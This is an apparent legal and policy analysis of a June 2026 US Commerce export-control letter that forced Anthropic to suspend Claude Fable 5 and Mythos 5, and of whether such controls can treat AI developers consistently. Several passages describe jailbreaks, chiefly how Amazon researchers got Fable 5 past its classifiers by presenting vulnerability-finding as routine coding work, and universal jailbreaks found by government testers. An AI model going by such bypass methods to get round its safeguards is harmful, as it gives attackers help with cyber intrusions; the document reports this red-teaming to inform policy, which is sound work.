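# Can US Export Controls on Frontier AI Be Applied Consistently Across Developers?

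## The June 2026 export control on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a government licence before any foreign person could use its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Export control law governs what leaves a country, mostly goods, software and technical know-how, and until then it had been applied to AI almost entirely through limits on advanced chips. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

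### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anthropic and its leading competitor, OpenAI, build frontier models. Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Anthropic does not release its weights, so its models are closed-weight. Some other developers make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers of a closed-weight model have remote access, which means they send requests over the internet and get answers back while the weights stay on the servers that run the model.

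Safeguards are the measures developers use to prevent misuse of a model. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they review past traffic for signs of abuse. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and stop the main model from answering when a request looks harmful.

A jailbreak is a way of getting past safeguards, often by wording a request so oddly that the classifier misses it. Anthropic's engineers distinguish a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. They also set their classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that someone can therefore beat a classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

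### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which in this law means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS publishes a list that assigns controlled items to numbered categories. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

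An export need not cross a border. Under the law, a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in Texas has exported it to the country that person comes from, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. A software engineer in California on a work visa is therefore a foreign person. Moving an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it on within a single foreign country is an in-country transfer.

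BIS usually changes its rules in public, but it can also tell one company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment period. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters typically name particular customers, and a broader public restriction often follows.

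### The order of June 2 and the launch of June 9

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also directed them to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". According to the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A general clause near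 the end left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The departments had 60 days, until August 1, to supply a definition. Commerce acted against Anthropic seven weeks before that deadline.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying the model's abilities into a rival system), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had started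 the programme in April to give a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies early access to its strongest hacking-capable models.

The two products differed almost entirely in their classifiers. In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever tested on cyber tasks, far ahead of Opus 4.8 at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks because Opus 4.8 was the model doing them. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore matter more than one of an ordinary model, since it could give access to Mythos 5's abilities. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a prize competition without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed in its announcement that the British government's AI Security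 Institute had made progress towards one in a short first trial.

Government staff had also examined Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that they had approved it (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the new executive order.

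### The June letter

Three days after the launch, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities. The central dispute of the following weeks was how serious this was. The parties also disagree about the phone calls that Friday. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough, and called its conduct reckless. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

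The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The government did not make it public, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and News Times reprinted Bloomberg's story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for a breach.

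The control was very broad, covering a hospital in Germany as much as a ministry in Beijing, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could file applications through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS changed or cancelled it by letter. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

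Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of ECRA, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, a section of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries of concern, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not describe how it might happen. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Several lawyers doubted that either provision covers people who only use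 a model over the internet.

Anthropic disabled both models that evening for every customer, including American ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was complying but disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to. One piece of evidence suggests that Lutnick wanted the worldwide shutdown. According to a reporter's post, preserved in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the model could not be out at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The post is a second-hand account of a private conversation, so it carries limited weight.

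### Talks and a partial return

Anthropic's staff spoke with officials almost every day from then on. On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday, senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department for a meeting, which Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

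Lutnick first eased the control on June 26 in a second letter, this one to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He cited "significant progress" and found that safeguards were now adequate for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations in an annex to the letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

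Semafor also tied the concern about diversion to a specific objection from US officials, who said Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

The June 26 letter did not restore access to Fable 5. For the next four days, selected institutions could again use the version with the cyber safeguards lifted, while the public still could not use the version with those safeguards in place. This order makes sense if the government's concern was who could reach the underlying model, since Lutnick could vet a list of institutions but not the general public. OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, and at the government's request it too went first to a small group of approved partners.

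### The conditions of June 30

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He added that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

His letter to the company, seen by Reuters and quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return. Anthropic would proactively look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. The second commitment is the broadest because it covers models that did not yet exist.

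Anthropic published its own, more detailed version the same day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding and debugging requests. It said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, had tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. For future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It was already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

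Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter set no criteria for reinstating it and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remained undisclosed.

Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 had also been lifted, but Anthropic at first limited access to the approved US organisations. It said it would coordinate with the government before readmitting its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

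### What the department left open

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on June 18, while the models were still offline. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) reproduces in full, they asked the department twelve questions. These included whether the ability that worried officials was unique to one developer, whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked whether it had sent an equivalent letter to any other developer or intended to.

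Three days earlier, Rozenshtein had cited reports that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Neither the letter that imposed the control nor the one that lifted it contained a test that another company could apply to its own model. Developers, customers and members of Congress were left to guess whether the department would have sent the same letter if the same jailbreak report had been about an equally capable model from another lab.

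## What it means to treat developers consistently

People who ask the Commerce Department to treat AI developers consistently may want one written rule for every developer, the same tests on every model, the same decision for models that are alike in the relevant respects, or an equal burden on every company. Officials can meet one of these demands while failing another, so calling the June control consistent or inconsistent means little without specifying which demand it meets or fails.

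### Four senses of consistency

A rule with the same wording for every developer can burden some far more than others. If BIS required a licence before any foreign person used any frontier model, a company that sold only to US defence agencies, which already check their staff's citizenship, could carry on almost as before. A company with millions of subscribers, known to it only by their email addresses, would have to shut its service, as Anthropic did in June, or start checking passports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told developers to consider whether they needed internal controls on their users' nationality. Some developers could build these controls far more cheaply than others.

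Using the same tests does not guarantee the same decision. Government examiners could give two labs' models identical tests, get identical scores and still restrict only one, because nobody had set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous. There was roughly this problem with jailbreaks in June. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that the industry had no shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is, so one official could call a bypass trivial and another could call the same bypass alarming. Examiners can also apply the same rule to two labs but test them differently. If the law restricts models that materially help an attacker break into networks, and examiners spend six weeks testing one lab's model with its safeguards off but accept another lab's own report, nobody can compare the two findings.

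Officials can treat developers consistently without a written rule. An official who restricted two equally dangerous models through two private letters would have treated their developers alike, even though neither could have predicted its letter. Officials can also publish a rule that binds every developer and then apply it inconsistently by enforcing it against only one.

An equal burden is the hardest of the four to achieve and the least reasonable to demand in full. A licence requirement that stops a start-up's only product may end the company, while Google would lose one product among many. Equalising the burden would mean treating the start-up's model more leniently even though it was just as dangerous. Developers have a stronger complaint about unequal burdens when officials could have chosen another measure. If a list of vetted customers would protect the country as well as a ban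 on foreign users, the ban hurts consumer services without making the country any safer than the list would.

### Striking out the company's name

Of the four, making the same decision for like models has the longest history in law and philosophy, but it is hard to apply because any two things are alike in some ways and different in others. The legal theorist Paul Gowder argues in *The strong version of the rule of law* that "treat like cases alike" gives officials too little guidance unless they also have some other way to know which features count. A city may reserve parking spaces for disabled drivers but not for white drivers, and the reason lies in the rule's purpose rather than its wording. Gowder's criterion is that the government must be able to offer its reasons for a distinction to everybody, including those it disadvantages. Two AI models may differ in maker, price, release date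 and skill at hacking, but only differences that bear on cyberattacks can justify treating them differently under a control meant to stop cyberattacks.

One way to check a decision for consistency is to remove the company's name from the reason given for it and ask which other models that reason covers. If it covers a model that officials have left alone, they should either treat that model the same way or give the public a further fact that distinguishes the two.

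American judges reason this way about agencies. In *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to Washington agencies, considered the case of two Kansas utilities that had overstated the electricity they transmitted and so overpaid their fees. The commission let one correct its figures after the deadline but refused the other. Three of its four reasons, such as the need for certainty about annual charges, applied "with equal force" to both utilities, so they could not explain why only one got an exception. The fourth was that the commission's own auditors had held up the first utility's filing. That would have distinguished the two, but the judges found no evidence that it was true, and they threw the order out. A fact used to justify different treatment must therefore be true and apply to only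 one of the parties.

In the June case, the result of the check depends on how the reason is worded. "Researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities" covers every model whose safeguards have been bypassed in the same way, and Anthropic maintained, according to Just Security, that the weaknesses at issue were minor and common to other models. "Foreign military intelligence might obtain the model" covers any capable model with customers abroad. "Researchers got past the safeguards on the model that is best at writing exploits" might cover only Anthropic's. The department never published a reason precise enough to check, so its defenders and critics can each supply the version that suits them.

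Even when an agency gives a precise reason for a decision, people can disagree about which other decisions to compare it with. In *Delta Air Lines, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, decided in August 2026, three Eleventh Circuit judges struck down an order ending a joint venture between Delta and Aeroméxico. The department had called Mexico's compliance with an "open skies" agreement, which frees airlines to choose routes and schedules, a necessary condition of approval. Yet it had approved two ventures at a Tokyo airport that the Japanese agreement didn't cover. All three judges found this inconsistency unacceptable, but they split over whether the department should have repeated the broad market study it makes when airlines first apply. The majority thought it should have. Judge Rosenbaum answered that ending an approval is a different kind of decision from granting one, and that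 only earlier withdrawals made a fair comparison.

AI developers could raise the same dispute. Officials stopped Fable 5 after its launch but asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before launch. They have reason to take more care with a released model, because a recall disrupts customers who already depend on it, but also reason to act faster, because attackers can already access it.

### Naming one company and catching one company

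A rule can single out one developer without naming it. Gowder imagines a legislature that may not name a particular man in a law barring him from legal practice, so it bars whoever lives at his address on a given day. A rule for "any general-purpose model released on June 9, 2026 by a company based in San Francisco" would single out Anthropic in the same way.

In 1987 Congress forbade the Federal Communications Commission to extend "current" waivers of a rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city. Rupert Murdoch controlled the only company that held such waivers. In *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), the D.C. Circuit called the clause "general in form but not in reality" and struck it down, applying a stricter standard than usual because the clause burdened a publisher. Because the clause covered only waivers in effect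 when the law passed, the next publisher to get an identical waiver could have sought an extension that Murdoch could not.

The 2024 statute that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market named TikTok, but it also set up a procedure for the president to apply the law to other apps controlled by hostile states. The D.C. Circuit (2024) and the Supreme Court both upheld it. Whether a rule names a company is therefore a poor guide to its neutrality. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would also cover a rival that later ended up in the same position. If it would, the rule can be neutral even if it covers only one company today.

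### Four hard cases

If one lab leads the field, a limit on hacking ability could apply to its model alone. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, an online forum post, argued that Anthropic had pulled clearly ahead with Mythos and Fable 5. That is one writer's opinion, but if it was right, a neutral rule would have covered only Anthropic in June. This would be fair as long as the runner-up came under the rule on reaching the same level. But officials would be singling out the leader if they looked at the scores first and then set the limit between the leader and the runner-up. They can guard against this by tying the limit to something an attacker could do, such as taking over a defended company network without help, and by setting it before they see the results.

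Two products can also share one set of weights and differ in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Whether they count as alike depends on which harm officials want to prevent. They are the same model to a thief who copies the weights, because safeguards that run as separate classifiers are not copied with them, but they are very different to a customer typing requests. Officials concerned about misuse by customers should therefore compare whole packages (the model, its safeguards and the people allowed to use it), which means comparing Fable 5 with a rival's public chatbot rather than with Mythos 5. On that basis, the department could consistently let Mythos 5 back first, since only vetted institutions would use it. A reason based on the weights alone would justify broader controls than the department imposed, because it would also cover models that other labs have built, not yet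 released, and let their foreign staff use.

Timing makes consistency harder. Suppose a second lab matches Mythos 5 four months later, when models that anyone can download come close to it. If officials restricted the first lab because of what its model could do, they must restrict the second as well. If they acted on added risk, meaning what a model lets a misuser do beyond what free tools already allow, they can leave the second lab alone, but they must then release the first lab the same day, since free tools have reduced its added risk too. They cannot keep restricting the first lab merely because it got there earlier. In upholding the TikTok law, the D.C. Circuit contrasted it with the Murdoch clause, where the only apparent difference between similar broadcasters was "an accident of timing". Timing also came up in the Kansas case, where the commission's lawyer argued at the hearing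 that the favoured utility's correction had arrived before the bills went out and the other's had not. The judges replied that the explanation came too late, and that if it was sound, the commission might have no good objection to corrections from any utility until the bills went out. Even when applied consistently, a control based on added risk penalises the first lab, which loses four months of sales that the second keeps. Developers can fairly object to that, though the risk in those months was real.

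The last case is a lab that refuses a request another lab accepts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, relays an official's account that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release; people close to Anthropic dispute parts of the government's story. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and the concerns behind the request were reportedly similar to those behind the control on Anthropic (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). OpenAI's agreement matters if it changed who could access the model. A licence requirement adds little once a developer has confined a model to a short list of approved partners, so officials could fairly require a licence only from the developer that had not restricted access in this way.

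A company's refusal alone is a much weaker ground for requiring a licence. Imposing one because a company said no turns the request into an order, and the June 2 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials can still treat a company's conduct as evidence of risk. The D.C. Circuit's TikTok opinion draws on an earlier ruling about Chinese-controlled telephone companies, whose "lack of candor and trustworthiness" had convinced the government that it could not rely on any agreement with them. Unlike lying to regulators, disagreeing with them about how serious a jailbreak is doesn't show that a company's promises are unreliable.

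### When officials may single out one company

Agencies with small staffs cannot pursue every violator at once, and the courts give them wide discretion over where to start. In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the Supreme Court let the commission decide whether an order against one firm's illegal pricing should take effect before its competitors faced the same restraint. The Seventh Circuit later objected in *Universal-Rundle* (1965) when the commission pursued a maker of plumbing fixtures over discounts common in its industry. The court observed that the firm had less than 6% of the market, while the largest maker had 32%. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1967. According to Lexplug's case summary, *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp*, judges may intervene only if the agency has plainly abused its discretion. Tait (1960), speaking for the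 commission, told an audience that it was "keenly aware" of the competitive disadvantage to the first firm restrained.

This is the best legal analogy for the June letter, but it is weaker than it looks because the Clayton Act already barred every manufacturer in those industries from certain kinds of price discrimination. The commission was only choosing whom to pursue first. No published rule bound AI developers in the same way, so as far as anyone outside the department could tell, Anthropic's rivals were not due for the same treatment later.

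An emergency is a stronger justification for singling out one developer. The D.C. Circuit Breaker, a blog about the court, says the judges who upheld a federal ban on one cybersecurity company's products relied on a precedent about Richard Nixon's papers. In that case, Congress could legislate about Nixon's papers alone because only his needed immediate attention. If officials believed on June 12 that a working bypass gave any subscriber access to Mythos 5's abilities, they did not have to survey the industry before acting.

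A company may also pose a risk that no other does. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court accepted different treatment of TikTok because of its "special characteristics", chiefly its scale and a hostile state's ability to exploit its control of the platform. The Court warned that a law aimed at anyone else would need "a distinct inquiry". In *Targeting TikTok*, law professor Zoldan (2024) agrees that a unique problem can call for individual treatment, but he also describes a familiar pattern behind such laws, in which politicians come to see a successful company as disloyal and then impose burdens on it that similar companies escape. Anthropic had been feuding with the administration for months, so both its critics and its defenders had reason to examine the stated risk closely.

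Whichever justification officials use will weaken over time unless they do more to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes Joseph Raz's view that governments must issue particular orders, but that "open and relatively stable general rules" should guide them. For an AI control, that means officials should soon restate their reason without the company's name, run the same tests on rival models, and restrict any with matching results. They should also tell the first company what would end the restriction and set a date for it to lapse unless a general rule replaces it. August 1, when the definition of a covered frontier model was due, would have been a natural date.

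The D.C. Circuit required less than this in its TikTok opinion. The judges thought Congress could have dealt with TikTok alone and written no general procedure, though they counted the procedure as a sign of good faith. They also relied on more than two years of negotiation with the company, whereas Anthropic had a few phone calls on one Friday. The department's best reason for not explaining more is that a detailed description of a jailbreak would help the next attacker. It could still have described the ability that worried it and left out the method. A Just Security article suggested public guidance on the threat, the steps that would relieve it, and whether other models were likely to share it. It conceded that an administration unwilling to regulate AI safety more broadly might have no tool except private, one-off letters.

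## Whether any lab could meet the standard applied in June

On the night it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that no lab could have met the standard officials had just applied to it. Anthropic wrote that applying the standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The argument depends on two premises, that the June letter was based on a narrow jailbreak and that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks. If both are true, a government that treated all labs alike would have to stop every new release. President Trump's officials could hardly have wanted that, since he had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing only ten days earlier. The evidence about other labs' models is much better than the evidence about the basis for the letter.

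### What the letter rested on

The June letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no details, so Anthropic had to infer the specific reason for it. Officials separately told the company by phone, and reporters anonymously, that the reason was the jailbreak. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites one of these officials as saying that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

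A jailbreak explains only half of the letter, which also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards for its vetted partners, so they had nothing to bypass. Officials were worried instead about who the partners were. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was the South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak set off a measure that some officials already wanted.

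The government may have had another reason for the order. Semafor's sources said it suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Use by a hostile group would justify an emergency order much better than a laboratory demonstration. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

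Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and denied that a phone call had prompted it, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. His claim is hard to check because officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

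### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises on handling software flaws, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper. She is not a neutral reader, because Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion, and she signed the open letter against the controls, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes a simple experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly recorded vulnerabilities, added new code with planted vulnerabilities, and gave both to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model. Fable 5 refused when they asked outright for a security review, but complied when they presented the job as ordinary programming work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the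 repairs.

Anthropic later described the same study and added, against its own interest, that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be the same output that Moussouris describes, since a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack.

Because the researchers used known and planted flaws, they could tell whether the model had found real problems. This was a good way to test whether Fable 5 would do work that its classifiers were supposed to block. It could not show that the bypass unlocked the ability that made Mythos dangerous, which was finding unknown flaws and chaining them into a complete attack. To show that, the researchers would have had to give the bypassed model a task that Mythos 5 could do and Opus 4.8 could not. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes such a test.

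Moussouris concluded that there had been no bypass, because defenders find, repair and test flaws every day and need a model that will help them. But Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to learn where a program is weak. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block such ambiguous requests, so Amazon had found a real gap in them, regardless of how useful it was to an attacker.

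Its value to attackers depends on what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic repeated Amazon's tasks on other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested also reproduced the single exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's model lines, so the exploit can't have been hard.

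Anthropic had the most to gain from these results, and it published no success rates or numbers of attempts. None of the eight named models is Google's. But Anthropic had spent two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted it. The roughly 100 security professionals who signed the open letter had already said much the same about GPT-5.5 and Kimi, though that was expert opinion rather than a test result. For the tasks in Amazon's paper, Fable 5's added risk was probably close to zero.

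The comparison covers only that paper. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday and Friday. According to Fox Business, officials believed the testers had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic understood the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If another company found something worse, Anthropic's tests would not have detected it.

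Anthropic also said that the other models found these flaws without a bypass. Researchers can't report a jailbreak of a model that answers when asked. A lab with looser filters could therefore have given attackers the same help as Fable 5 without risking the kind of report that led to Fable 5 being taken down. If officials act on bypasses alone, they give labs a reason to block less.

### Jailbreaks of other labs' models

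*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why narrow jailbreaks are so common. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. It learns this distinction only approximately, so it will always answer some harmful requests.

The testing record supports this. In January, Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts against one of its defences, over more than 1,700 hours, and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. The institute then got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in multi-step tasks, although Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal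 jailbreaks that government testers found in earlier safeguards and that the company used to improve its filters.

The GPT-5.5 result is hard to reconcile with a control based on a bypass. Government testers had found a far broader bypass in that rival model two months earlier, and the Commerce Department had not restricted it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint, saying that the technique in Amazon's report also worked on GPT-5.5. It argued that the department would have applied the control across the industry if national security were the real reason.

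Anthropic's premise about other models is therefore sound. Whether the same standard would halt every release depends on what officials wanted fixed. Officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. No lab knows how to build those. By the end of June, officials had settled for much less.

### The repaired filter

Anthropic said that the few responses that got past its new classifier lacked the detail an attacker would need. The block rate of more than 99% applies to one known technique, so it provides little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. Anthropic expected more jailbreaks and opened a programme inviting researchers to submit them. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown, a submission to that programme could justify another. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for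 Progress, another think tank, warned that the directive could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new filter stopped. Before the company announced the filter, Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right that the model would become worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the loss falls hardest on organisations that need AI's help most and will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that every American lab now has a reason to filter too much, to avoid being singled out next.

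If CAISI did judge both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had alarmed officials. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony that CAISI makes such assessments. The two can be consistent if CAISI also judged the underlying model so dangerous that even very strong safeguards were not enough. But then one more classifier and a set of promises would hardly have been enough on June 30 either.

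Other large labs could meet the terms on which Fable 5 came back. They would have to block the reported technique, keep looking for others and let the government test the result. That might take a few weeks and annoy their programmers, but they could still release their models.

### The government's case

Officials never accepted that Fable 5 was an ordinary model with an ordinary flaw, and they could quote Anthropic in support. The company said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and it kept Mythos 5 from the public for this reason. Fable 5 was the same model with filters added. Kahn reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK institute tests hacking. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people can easily get past the filters, Fable 5 could pose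 a foreseeable danger large enough that governments would step in if it came from another technology. According to Coinlive's second-hand summary, David Sacks said that Anthropic had itself called Mythos a "cyber weapon", so it was up to the company to fix the flaw.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This was the closest anyone in government came in June to a neutral standard, since it would also apply to a rival's model that reached the same level. But it included no test for whether a model had reached that level, and developers could learn of it only from the press.

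Hacking ability set Anthropic's model apart in June and bears directly on the harm officials feared, but it was not enough by itself to trigger a control. An earlier Mythos model had been in use since April, and officials had helped choose who got it. Their actions best fit a rule that a developer may not offer a model of Mythos's ability to the public once someone has bypassed its safeguards.

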